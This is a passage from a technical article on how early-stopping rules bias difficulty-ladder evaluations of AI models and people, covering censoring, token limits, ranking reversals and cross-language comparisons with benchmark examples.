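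Ignorability applies to the likelihood and to estimates based on it. It doesn't make a raw total or average accurate, because neither uses the likelihood to adjust for the difficulty of the levels the system did and didn't try. In the five-level example, the stopping rule depends only on observed answers, yet one average is 63% and the other is 75%, when the true value is 69%.

The fitted curve must also have roughly the right shape, and a test that stops at the first failure provides very little evidence about shape. Unless the system passes every level, the record is a series of passes followed by one failure, and the curve that best fits it drops straight from 100% to 0% at the failed level. The tester can get a more realistic estimate by assuming how gradually the curve declines, perhaps based on tests of similar systems, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on that assumption. A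 rule that allows more failures provides more evidence about shape, because the record shows whether the system passes any levels after its first failure.

A correct likelihood can still give a biased estimate when there are few results. Take a system that passes every level with the same probability p, and suppose the tester knows that the levels are equally hard. After k passes and one failure, the best estimate of p by maximum likelihood is k/(k + 1). Its average over many runs is

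1 + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)/p.

For a system that passes 98% of the time, the average estimate is 92%, as in the long ladder above. For a system that passes 90% of the time, it is 74%. Most of the estimates are not far off, but a failure on the very first trial gives an estimate of 0%, and no run can give an estimate above 100% to balance it. The bias shrinks as results accumulate. When the true slip rate is 2%, the estimated rate averages about 2.2% if the tester continues until the tenth failure, compared with about 8% if the tester stops at the first.

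Wolfe similarly finds that when an intelligence test stops after three errors in a row, treating the unseen items as missing gives less biased Rasch estimates than scoring them as wrong, though some bias remains.

The stopping rule can also affect how uncertain an estimate appears. Dai and Fan simulated a model with 96% accuracy up to its limit and 12% beyond it, and calculated an interval that should contain the limit 95% of the time. The interval contained the limit in 94% of simulations with a fixed number of trials, but in only 90% to 92% when testing stopped as soon as the limit seemed clear. Some of those tests had stopped with only a few trials above the limit. The drop in coverage is modest, given that the rule can save thousands of trials on a ladder with a ceiling of 3,000.

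### What early stopping saves and costs

The case for stopping early is that it saves time and limits fatigue, and that the remaining trials probably wouldn't change the result much. Basaraba, Yovanoff and Ketterlin-Geller, in *Establishing a Stopping Rule for an Instructionally Informative Diagnostic Assessment*, argue that little information is likely to be lost if the items run from easy to hard.

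A full set of Wechsler tests can take 120 minutes, with one examiner per child. Chen and colleagues add that children who keep failing may become frustrated and start guessing. If they do, the extra answers could make the score less accurate, so a stopping rule could improve the test as well as shorten it.

The Rasch model partly supports the claim about information. In this model, the information a trial gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is greatest when p is 50%. A trial with a 5% chance of success gives about a fifth of that maximum, and one with a 1% chance gives about one twenty-fifth. Trials far above the limit therefore give little information, but a tester can identify them only after locating the limit reasonably well.

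Fewer of the reasons for stopping a test early apply to AI systems than to people. A model doesn't get tired or discouraged over separate trials, as long as each one starts afresh. Cost is still a good reason to stop, but when answers are short and cheap to generate, there is little reason to stop after one or two failures.

*Evaluating Stopping Rules for Fixed-Form Formative Assessments* (Basaraba, Yovanoff and colleagues, 2020) examined how quickly a test of algebra readiness could stop. The study used 48 students' answers to 32 multiple-choice items in three parts. Each part went from easy to hard and ended after three errors in a row. The researchers calculated how often students got the next item right after one or two errors.

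| Part of the test | Next item right after one error | Next item right after two errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 19% |
| 3 | 47% | 46% |

A single error was weak evidence that a student had reached a limit. Two errors in a row were much stronger evidence in the first two parts, but in the third part students still had almost an even chance of answering the next item correctly. An item response model, which took the difficulty of each item into account, gave more consistent estimates of that chance, at about 50% after one error, 29% after two and 15% to 19% after three.

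The researchers also found that each part needed at least eight items before the answers were consistent enough with one another. The ability estimates became noticeably more reliable between the first and second error in a row, but improved little after a third. The researchers recommended giving at least eight items and then stopping after two errors in a row.

This is a reasonable compromise for a classroom test, but its stopping standard is fairly loose. The test can end when the student is more likely than not to miss the next item, even if the chance of a right answer is still more than one in four. That could easily be too early for a test meant to find the hardest task someone can do.

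The earlier analysis by Basaraba, Yovanoff and Ketterlin-Geller, with 55 students, contains a more striking exception. In one section of the test, students who had just made two errors in a row got the next item right 70% of the time. The sample was small, and the items may not have been in the right order of difficulty for these students. If so, a series of errors may mean only that the student met a few unusually hard items before easier ones.

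Chen and colleagues measured how stricter stopping rules would affect scores on the picture vocabulary test. They took the answers of 209 six-year-olds to a Norwegian version with the usual eight-error rule and calculated what each child would have scored if the test had stopped after fewer errors, with no credit for later answers.

| Errors in a block that end the test | Median number of words tested | Mean score | Rank correlation with the eight-error scores | Extra children flagged for follow-up |
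|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (current rule) | 108 | 73 | – | – |
| 7 | 84 | 69 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 5 | 72 | 62 | 0.76 | 24% |

The rank correlation shows how well the stricter rule preserves the order of the children, where 1 means no change. The last column shows false alarms in a screening programme that follows up children with low scores. The seven-error rule looks quite good by these measures, since it removes 24 words from the median test and leaves 60% of the scores unchanged, but one child would have lost 30 points and dropped 58 percentile ranks. An average can hide a large error like this, as it did in Wolfe and Linacre's simulation.

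Chen and colleagues consider the seven-error rule suitable for research on groups, where a few large errors matter less, but not for diagnosing an individual child. The publishers of the Wechsler children's test applied stricter criteria to their own rules: a rank correlation of at least 0.98, changes to fewer than 5% of the scores, and an average difference of no more than two points. The seven-error rule fails all three, even though it differs from the current rule by only one error.

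The best rule also varies between groups. If no more than 10% of children may be wrongly flagged, the data suggest stopping after seven errors for six-year-olds and six errors for four-year-olds. The rule should be more lenient when test-takers guess more or when the order of difficulty doesn't suit the group. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is probably no universal rule and recommend that publishers show how each possible rule affects accuracy and test length.

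Chen and colleagues' comparison treats the eight-error scores as correct, although that rule had ended most of the tests early. Only five of the 209 children reached the last word, so the data can't show how many points children lose under the current rule. Chen and colleagues would prefer data from people who answered every item. Evaluators can often collect such data from AI systems fairly easily by running a few models on the whole ladder. They can then calculate the score each model would have received under each stopping rule.

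## How stopping rules affect comparisons between models

A stopping rule can change how models rank because it may lower some scores more than others. The loss depends on how often a model slips, how much it writes before answering, and whether the tester used the same rule for every model. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* is a useful case because it reports its stopping rule, the number of valid trials, and the uncertainty of each result. It tests sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

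The test has three phases. In the first, the prompt gives a chain of rules ("if A then B", "if B then C"), states that the first item holds and asks whether the last one does. The chain starts at one step and doubles in length at each level, up to 128 steps. In the second phase, the chain always has four steps, and the prompt adds 1 to 128 irrelevant rules, called distractors. The third phase uses a five-step chain with the same numbers of distractors, plus a statement that contradicts a step in the middle. The model must answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

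The third phase has 40 prompts per level instead of 20, with the contradiction first in half of them and last in the rest. Most runs end at the model's breaking point, the first level where its accuracy falls below 95%. Every model gets identical prompts, so none can score higher by getting easier ones. But when two models are compared, this helps only up to the level where the first of them stops.

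### Results close to the cut-off

Several entries in the results rest on one or two answers, or on very few valid trials.

| Model | Level | Correct answers | 95% interval for accuracy | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 distractors | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 64 distractors | 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 64 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 128 steps | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | none |
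| gpt-oss-20b | 128 steps | 18 of 18 | 82–100% | none |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 128 steps | 3 of 3 | 44–100% | none |

Llama has the lowest breaking point of the sixteen models in the distractor phase, but its interval includes the 95% cut-off, and with one more correct answer it would have gone on to 64 distractors. DeepSeek-R1 reached that level, so it must have got at least 19 of 20 right at 32 distractors, which may be only one more than Llama. It then got just 13 right at 64. DeepSeek-R1's breaking point is twice Llama's, but Llama was not tested at 64 distractors and might have done better there than DeepSeek-R1.

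Three models, including Gemma 4 E2B, got 19 of 20 right on the longest chains and count as never breaking. One more error would have given each of them a breaking point of 128. Even a score of 20 out of 20 has a confidence interval that starts at 84%, so 20 trials can't establish that a model's accuracy is above 95%. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is a convention and discuss borderline cases.

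### Unequal reply limits

The Phi-4 entry has only three valid trials because the researchers exclude trials that exceed the model's limits, as the other 17 did. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 51% chance of getting three out of three right, but only a 7% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20. Exclusions therefore make it much easier for a weak model to count as never breaking.

Invalid trials can also make the rule stricter. A model with 20 valid trials can make one error and continue, but with 19, one error lowers its accuracy to 94.7% and ends the run. For a model that is right 98% of the time, having 19 valid trials instead of 20 lowers the chance of continuing from 94% to 68%. gpt-oss-20b had 18 valid trials at 128 steps, so any error would have ended its run.

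Phi-4-reasoning-plus seems to appear twice in the benchmark, since both entries cite the same technical report. One has a context window (the space for the prompt and reply together) of 8,192 tokens, and the other has 32,768. Their accuracies in the contradiction phase, 71% with the smaller window and 48% with the larger, are very weak evidence about which setting is better. The 71% is five correct answers out of seven, all on prompts where the contradiction came first. The version with the larger window completed all 40 trials, and it also did better on that kind of prompt.

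Giving every model the same limits is difficult. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used questions hard enough that many runs timed out. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below their maximum effort because they would otherwise have timed out too often. A question counted as wrong after three failed attempts. The lower effort settings probably avoided some failures, but the results don't show the best these models can do. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends stating the output budget and the stopping behaviour with every benchmark result.

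### Unequal stopping

Two of the larger models, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Gemma 3 27B, were exempt from the stopping rule. Each ran all eight levels of the contradiction phase, a total of 320 trials. Mistral got one right and Gemma got none. The other fourteen models scored below 95% at the first level, which had one distractor, so their tests ended there.

The researchers explain that they exempted the two models because running them takes less compute. These models answer directly, in at most 128 tokens, while the larger reasoning models can use up to 8,192. The full run was useful because it shows that the two models don't recover when the prompt has more distractors. But it would have been more informative for the reasoning models, whose accuracy at the first level ranged from 8% to 73% and could have risen or fallen at later levels. The results table also lists averages over 1 to 128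 distractors next to results for one distractor, and the two aren't directly comparable.

Mistral Small's only correct answer came at 128 distractors, seven levels after the rule would have ended the test. One success in 320 trials is negligible, but a test that stops at the first bad level would miss any later recovery, however large.

### A ladder that one answer can climb

The correct answer to every prompt in the first two phases is "True", and in the third it is always "Indeterminate". A program that always printed "True" would have no breaking point in the first two phases and would score zero in the third. Four of the seven models that answer directly have the same results, except that one of them, Mistral Small, got one third-phase answer right. These models may well be following the chains, but their results in the first two phases can't distinguish that from always answering "True".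 The other three models made enough errors in the distractor phase to rule out that they always answer "True".

The researchers acknowledge that a preference for certain answers could explain some of the differences between phases, and they call for a better balance of correct answers. They also note that the prompt has no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when the rules conflict. Some models may detect the contradiction and still answer "True". A stricter stopping rule wouldn't help, because a model that always gives the expected answer never triggers it.

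### Ranking censored scores

Fourteen of the sixteen models have no breaking point in the first phase, so their scores are censored at 128 steps. Entering 128 for them would tie them with the two models that did break at 128, while entering 256, the next level if the ladder continued, would record a result that was never measured.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) ranks patients in pairs, using only the pairs that can be compared. On a difficulty ladder, a tester using this method can order two models if both have exact scores that differ, or if one has an exact score and the other is known to be higher. The tester can't order two models that both passed the top level, or a model that failed at level 64 and one that ran out of budget after passing level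 16.

The sixteen models form 120 pairs. The chain-length phase ranks one model above the other in only 28 of them, and the distractor phase does so in 74. The researchers could rank more pairs by adding harder levels or more levels between the existing ones. Five models share a breaking point of 128 distractors, but there is no level between 64 and 128, so their actual limits could differ by almost a factor of two. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties as a simple check for this problem.

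Another option is to separate tied models with a second score. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested nine models on scheduling problems in which some tasks have to finish before others start. The test has 200 levels of ten problems each, and each level adds one ordering rule. A model's breakpoint is the first level where it solves fewer than 70% of the problems, but the results cover all 200 levels. The paper also reports a weighted average of the pass rates, in which level 200 counts 200 times as much as level 1.

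On one set of problems, OpenAI's o3 never scored below 70%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 70% at level 199. o3 therefore ranks higher by breakpoint, but Gemini has the higher weighted average, at 0.899 against 0.886. With only ten problems per level, one unlucky batch could explain Gemini's breakpoint.

Models that both reach the top level of one test can also differ widely on another. On a harder set with equipment downtime, deadlines and tasks that can't overlap, o3 and GPT-5 both scored at least 70% at every level, with weighted averages of 0.931 and 0.924. When Jain and Wetter presented similar problems as a data centre migration, o3 broke at level 49 and GPT-5 at level 95.

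### When success curves cross

Even with the same stopping rule and budget and plenty of trials, the ranking can depend on the accuracy the tester requires. Suppose model A solves 99.9% of tasks up to level 30 and none beyond it, while model B solves 93% up to level 60 and none beyond it. Model A ranks higher if the tester requires 99% accuracy, but model B ranks higher if the tester requires only 90%.

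| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% threshold level | 30 | none |
| 50% threshold level | 30 | 60 |
| Mean first-failure score | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Mean number of levels passed, stopping below 95% on 20 trials | 29.9 | 1.4 |
| Mean highest level passed, one trial per level | 30.0 | 59.9 |

Model A is the better choice for tasks up to level 30 if avoiding errors is important. Only model B can complete any tasks at levels 31 to 60, but the two strict rules usually end its run long before it reaches them. A reader who saw only the scores from those rules would wrongly conclude that model A is better at hard tasks.

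If each model has a constant error rate per step, their curves of success rate against task length can't cross. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) shows that when each step succeeds with probability p, the success rate first falls below a threshold s at log(s)/log(p) steps, rounded up to a whole number. A model that gets 99% of steps right falls below 95% success at 6 steps and below 50% at 69 steps. A model that gets 98% right falls below the same thresholds at 3 and 35 steps. The first model is ahead by about a factor of two at both thresholds. The choice of threshold can reverse the order only if the curves have different shapes.

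In some of the scheduling results, an early stop would have reversed the ranking. On the harder set of problems, o4-mini broke at level 25 and Grok 4 at level 40, but o4-mini has the higher weighted average, 0.259 against 0.183. Levels 1 to 39 carry less than 4% of the total weight, so most of o4-mini's lead must come from harder levels. If Jain and Wetter had stopped each model at its breakpoint and counted the remaining levels as failures, o4-mini would have lost more than nine tenths of its score, falling to at most 0.016, while Grok 4 would have scored at least 0.027.

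Models with similar breakpoints can also have very different overall results. On a set without the extra constraints, Claude 4 Sonnet broke at level 39 and DeepSeek-R1 at level 41, but their weighted averages are 0.333 and 0.064. Claude clearly kept solving many harder problems after its breakpoint, while DeepSeek-R1 solved few.

The weighted average isn't neutral either, because it gives most of the weight to the hardest levels. Someone who only schedules small projects would have good reason to prefer Grok 4 to o4-mini. An average over a benchmark always depends on how many questions the benchmark has at each difficulty, so the best weighting is one that matches the user's own tasks.

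Partial progress can be misleading in the same way. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test with 180 tasks per model, Google's Gemini reached the first required stop in 70.0% of tasks and OpenAI's Sol in 67.8%. But Gemini completed only 26.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.9% for Sol. Gemini's early lead was four tasks, which could easily be chance, while Sol's lead in completed tasks was 31.

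### Agent tasks that end at the first failure

Multi-stage agent tasks often have to stop early because each stage starts from the result of the previous one. In *I2O2I-Nav*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots that have to leave a building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object there. They compared two systems that use the same navigation models. One runs the stages in a fixed chain, while the other is an agent that checks whether each stage is complete and can replan if it isn't.

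The agent completed 4.02% of the full missions and the fixed chain completed 1.15%, which is consistent with 7 and 2 successes in 174 missions. These counts are too small to show much about where the agent is better. The shorter trips are more useful because Shu and colleagues report how often each system passed the second stage after passing the first.

| Trip | System | Whole trip | First stage | Second stage, if reached |
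|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a building, then travel outdoors | Fixed chain | 14.0% | 20.5% | 68% |
| | Agent | 30.5% | 42.5% | 72% |
| Travel outdoors, then enter a building | Fixed chain | 12.5% | 73.0% | 17% |
| | Agent | 32.5% | 71.5% | 45% |

The agent more than doubles the success rate on both trips. On the first trip, it is much better at getting out of the building and about as good outdoors. On the second, its whole advantage comes from finding the entrance. The second-stage rates may not be directly comparable, because each system attempts that stage only on the trips where it passed the first, and these sets of trips may differ in difficulty.

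Small differences in pass rates per segment can add up to a large gap over a whole task. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) gave six models 105 computer tasks, most of them with six segments, and ended each run at the first failed segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed about 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to completion rates of 47% and 16%.

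The stopping rule also distorts comparisons of how many turns models need. GLM averaged 26 turns per run, the fewest of the six models, while Claude averaged 36. In successful runs, however, GLM averaged 43 turns and Claude 38. GLM's overall average is low largely because so many of its runs ended early.

A test can also let the agent continue after a failure. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to build a software feature in stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had passed. After a failed stage, the agents passed the tests of the next stage's new behaviour 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Counting every stage after a failure as failed would be wrong in more than a fifth of cases. But stopping at the first failure loses much less information here than in a series of separate puzzles, where failing one puzzle doesn't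 make the next one harder.

A tester can find out whether an agent could have handled the later stages by starting it on each stage from a correct version of the earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites an agent that had a 93.2% success rate on work with the scikit-learn software library when the stages were independent and 21.1% when they were continuous. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone planning to leave the agent alone with the whole job, but the higher one shows that the agent can complete most of the stages individually.

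## How stopping rules affect comparisons between languages

A model often gets a lower maximum when a tester translates the same puzzles into another language. The model may reason less well in that language, but the drop may also have other causes. A test that stops at the first failure usually can't distinguish these causes, because the differences between them show only when the tester runs every difficulty level.

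| Cause of the lower score | Typical pattern over the whole ladder |
|---|---|
| Lower limit | Accuracy falls at a lower level and doesn't recover |
| Higher slip rate | Isolated failures at all levels, with passes above them |
| Faulty translation or answer parsing | Failures on particular questions or answer formats, often in several models |
| Replies that need more tokens | Failures begin where replies reach the length limit |

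### Slips and limits

Suppose a model is capable of solving every task on the ladder in languages A and B, but slips on 1% of tasks in A and 3% in B. The formula for a constant slip rate, (1 − e)/e, gives expected first-failure scores of 99 and 32, a threefold gap with no difference in capacity. In a third language, C, the model also slips on 1% of tasks but can't solve any above level 39.

| Language | Slip rate | Limit | Mean first-failure score | Mean passes, levels 1–39 | Mean passes, levels 40–100 |
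|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | none | 99 | 38.6 | 60.4 |
| B | 3% | none | 32 | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| C | 1% | 39 | 32 | 38.6 | 0 |

The first-failure score doesn't distinguish language B from language C. A curve fitted to all 100 levels does, because it estimates the slip rate from failures followed by passes at higher levels, and the limit from the level where the passes end. Even three extra trials after the first failure help a lot, because the model almost always passes at least one of them in language B, but passes none in language C once it is beyond level 39.

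Comparing two slip rates takes far more data. With 100 trials per language, about 22% of comparisons would find no more failures in B than in A. A tester would need roughly 770 trials per language for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Translation and answer parsing

An error in a test can look like a weakness in the model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated from English into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. But the scoring program was written for English number formats, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Accepting French formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The gap between the two languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.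 The Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the scoring program had not accepted answers in Bengali numerals.

On a difficulty ladder, the French parsing error would look like a limit on the model's ability, because the program would read answers below 1,000 correctly and misread larger ones written with a dot. Reading a few of the failed replies would reveal the mistake, but adding more levels or trials would not.

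A translation error in a template can be worse, since it may affect every level. The German translation of one MGSM question left out the word "not", which changed the question from how many girls weren't in the scouts to how many were.

Machine translation isn't necessarily a problem. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) used 25 questions from an international school test that has official translations in 43 languages. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on Google Translate's. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because a single question that the models always get wrong lowers a language's score by 4 points.

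### Token cost as a hidden stopping rule

The same text usually takes more tokens in other languages than in English. How many more depends on the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that Google's tokenizer uses at most 3.4 times as many tokens for any tested script as for English, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's use about 13 times as many for Khmer.

A limit on reply length can end a test earlier in languages that need more tokens for the same working. Suppose a puzzle takes 100 tokens of working per level in English and 255 in Thai, and replies in both languages are limited to 10,000 tokens. The model runs out of space after level 100 in English and after level 39 in Thai.

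Goyal and Ray (2026) measured the ratio of 2.55 for Thai in *Mind the Cap*, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They gave it the MGSM problems in German, Thai and Swahili, and had it either solve them in the original language or translate them into English first. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 6% of the Thai problems directly in Thai and 48% by translating first. With a limit of 652 tokens, which allows for the extra tokens Thai needs, it solved 45% directly in Thai. Most of the gap at 256 tokens came from replies that the limit had cut short.

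However, more tokens helped the translation method too. At 4,096 tokens, it solved about 88% of the problems, compared with 47% when working in Thai. The 41-point gap is not due to truncation. Goyal and Ray caution, though, that it doesn't prove weaker reasoning in Thai, because the two methods differ in several ways.

A tight token limit can even reverse the result. At 128 tokens, the model solved more problems by working directly in Swahili (9%) than by translating first (under 1%), because the translation used up the tokens. With ample tokens, translating first scored 23 points higher. Goyal and Ray recommend reporting accuracy at a range of limits, which is safer than scaling one limit by a fixed ratio for each language. Their ratios came from parallel sentences, but the model's Thai working was only about twice as long as its English working.

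Counting words doesn't solve the problem either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. One model trained to reason in Greek cost more to run than the original, which reasoned in English, even where it used fewer words.

### Full ladders in seven languages

In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) ran complete ladders in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. They used five kinds of puzzle that a computer can generate at any size.

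| Puzzle | What the model has to find | Measure of difficulty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Final wealth after a shuffled list of transactions | Transactions | 100–600 |
| Rooms and keys | The room reached after using a series of keys | Rooms | 32–2,090 |
| Uncertain moves | The eight most likely positions after 15 moves with random outcomes | Positions | 9–61 |
| Friends | The shortest chain of friends between two people | Friendships | 70–720 |
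| Tournament | A full ranking of the players from match results | Matches | 100–400 |

Each ladder has 20 levels, with 50 questions per level in each language. The same random seeds generate the questions in every language, so a difference in scores can't come from harder puzzles in one language. Testing four models takes about 140,000 prompts in total.

The design makes translation and parsing errors unlikely. Each prompt combines about five sentence templates, which native speakers checked, and people have codes such as A1234 instead of names. The instructions for formatting the answer are always in English. For two of the models, the researchers translated templates from the languages with the largest gaps back into English and found no significant change in accuracy.

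They then fitted a curve to the results in each language, using a formula from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. That work assumes that small errors build up as a model processes a long input, and that the answer is wrong once their combined size passes a threshold. The errors can point in q independent directions, and their typical size grows in proportion to the difficulty c. Accuracy is then

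f(c) = P(X < q/(r × c²)),

where r is a basic noise rate and X is a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom, meaning the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)). For any given q, quadrupling r halves every threshold level, while a change in q alters how steeply the curve falls. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent chance of error per token fitted their data poorly. Their own formula fitted most of their tasks well, and it explained more than 97% of the variation in accuracy for every model and puzzle in XLGoBench.

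The formula has no separate term for slips, so its predicted accuracy always approaches 100% on easy tasks. It couldn't properly describe language B above, where the model fails 3% of tasks at every level. This matters little here, because accuracy was close to 100% in all seven languages at the easiest levels, and a slip rate of a few per cent can't produce gaps of 20 points or more.

Jain and colleagues summarise the gap between English and another language in one number, the "signed max divergence". They find the level where the two languages' curves are furthest apart and subtract the other language's accuracy from the English accuracy. On the rooms puzzle, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a divergence of 53 points for Hindi, with accuracy of 86% in English and 32% in Hindi at 667 rooms. The published accuracies imply that its curves fall to 50% at roughly 1,000 rooms in English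 and 500 in Hindi.

Each model has 30 comparisons with English, one for each puzzle and language.

| Model | Significant gaps in favour of English | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 53 points (Hindi, rooms) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 61 points (Arabic, merchant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 44 points (Tamil, rooms) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 | 21 points (Arabic, merchant) |

Models did worst in Tamil and Telugu, scoring significantly below English in 13 of 20 comparisons for each, compared with 10 for Arabic, 9 for Hindi, 7 for Japanese and 6 for Chinese. The only significant gap in the other direction was for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which solved the friends puzzle with 259 friendships 71% of the time in Chinese and 45% in English. Language made little difference for most models on that puzzle, but nearly every model showed gaps on the tournament puzzle.

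The number of significant gaps may be too high. Each gap is measured at the level where the two languages differ most, so it is rarely zero even when a model is equally good in both. All six comparisons for a puzzle also use the same English results, so an unusually good English run would widen all six gaps. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 to 60 points.

It is less clear whether token use contributes to the gaps. The researchers compared each language's gap with the average length of the model's reasoning, and only 2 of 20 correlations were significant. But with only six languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this check could easily miss a moderate effect. The models' reasoning was mostly in English whatever the prompt's language, which should reduce differences in reasoning length but not in puzzle length.

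### A range calibrated on English

Jain and colleagues chose the difficulty range for each puzzle by testing Gemini 3 Flash in English, where it was nearly always right at the lowest level and nearly always wrong at the highest. If accuracy falls sooner in another language, it will be near zero at more of the levels, and further trials at those levels provide little information. On the rooms puzzle, the model's average accuracy over the range was 53% in English and 30% in Hindi.

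A more serious problem arises when a ladder starts at a level where accuracy in one language has already fallen. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed an easier range, so the researchers started its merchant ladder at 10 transactions instead of 100. At 122 transactions, it was right 88% of the time in English and 27% in Arabic. A ladder starting at 100 would have covered most of the English decline but missed most of the Arabic one. If that ladder had used one trial per level and stopped at the first failure, the Arabic run would probably have ended at the first level.

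A test that stops at too low a difficulty can hide a model's advantage in a language other than English. The model might still be solving puzzles at the last level in that language, so its score there would be censored. A short pilot in every language would help the tester choose a range of difficulty that includes the point where performance declines in each one.

Using one ladder for every language also assumes that higher levels are harder in all of them. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained simple predictors to estimate the difficulty of maths problems from a model's internal activity in one language, and these predictors ranked the problems fairly well in 20 others. However, the difficulty scores came from human test-takers, so the result doesn't show that the models fail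 in the same order in every language.

### Programming languages

In programming, a syntax error is often like a slip, because a single one can make an otherwise correct program fail. Compile errors, which stop a program from running, were the most common failure for every model in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026). They also become more frequent on harder tasks. In *PROBE* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's compile error rate rose from 2% on the easiest problems to 10% on the hardest.

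There is also good evidence of real differences in ability. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on the same benchmarks in nine programming languages. The models did well in Python and Java, and sometimes about as well in less common languages such as Lua and Julia. They did far worse in Gleam and MoonBit, which have very little training material.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) comes close to providing a separate ladder for each programming language, with 80 problems per language in four tiers. It uses deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck. Most results above the easiest tier were 0%, so stopping after that tier would have lost little information, but the testers know this only because they ran the harder tiers. No published ladder seems to show how stopping early changes a comparison between programming languages.

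### When the tasks differ

Many benchmarks use different tasks for each language, so a language can look difficult just because its tasks are difficult. An older example is *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), in which AI agents fix reported problems in real software. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take a person. Fixes estimated to take up to 15 minutes count as easy, up to an hour as medium, and anything longer as hard. The table shows how many problems Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved with MopenHands, one of three agent systems in the study.

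| Difficulty | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 141 (11%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Medium | 14 of 153 (9%) | 8 of 105 (8%) |
| Hard | 2 of 134 (1.5%) | 7 of 241 (2.9%) |
| All | 32 of 428 (7.5%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

Claude scored higher in Go overall, but higher in JavaScript on both the easy and the hard problems. This is because two thirds of the JavaScript problems are hard, compared with under a third of the Go problems. If the Go problems had the same mix as the JavaScript ones, Claude's Go score would fall to 4.0%, below its JavaScript score. The overall scores therefore can't establish which language Claude is better at, though the counts are too small to show that it is better at JavaScript.

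The same adjustment has a large effect on the comparison with Python, where Claude solved 52% of the problems. With the JavaScript mix of difficulties, Claude's Python score would be about 23%, so the mix accounts for more than half of the 47-point gap between the two languages. The remaining 18 points could reflect ability, but the agent systems had also been designed for Python.

Limits on the agents may have affected the languages differently too. Two of the three systems often used up their 50 rounds of interaction without finishing. In some TypeScript projects, the list of files was too long for the model's context window, so the third system couldn't start looking for the fault.

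Task difficulty can also vary when the model chooses which language to write in. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Even the strongest models had median pass rates 15 to 20 points lower when the original was in C or C++ than when it was in Go. Since the models could write the new version in another language, the difference may reflect the programs more than the models' skill in C.

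### Agent tasks in ten human languages

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on problems that arise in particular languages and regions, such as fitting Japanese text into a fixed-width display. It has 300 tasks, 30 in each of ten languages, and native speakers wrote most of them. Each of six models attempted every task five times. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% overall, with scores ranging from 74% in Spanish to just over 50% in its weakest languages. All three leading models scored lowest in German and Hindi.

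These scores are a poor measure of how well the models understand each language. For three of the languages, Kim and colleagues gave the three leading models the same tasks with English instructions, and the pass rates changed by at most 7 points. The difficulty came mainly from the tasks themselves, which differed between languages.

The mix of tasks can affect a comparison between languages, as Serbian and Korean show. Half of the Serbian tasks involve converting text, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% overall. Two thirds of the Korean tasks are in a category that covers cultural knowledge, where it scored 58%. If it performed equally well in every language within each category, the difference in mix alone would put Serbian about 5 points ahead. The actual gap was 15 points, so most of it must come from something else, such as ability or the difficulty of the individual tasks.

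The benchmark's difficulty labels can't separate those two explanations. Kim and colleagues based the labels on how often the six models passed each task, so a task that is hard for everyone gets the same label as one the models fail because they know little about the language. Kim and colleagues describe their comparisons between languages as "descriptive rather than controlled".

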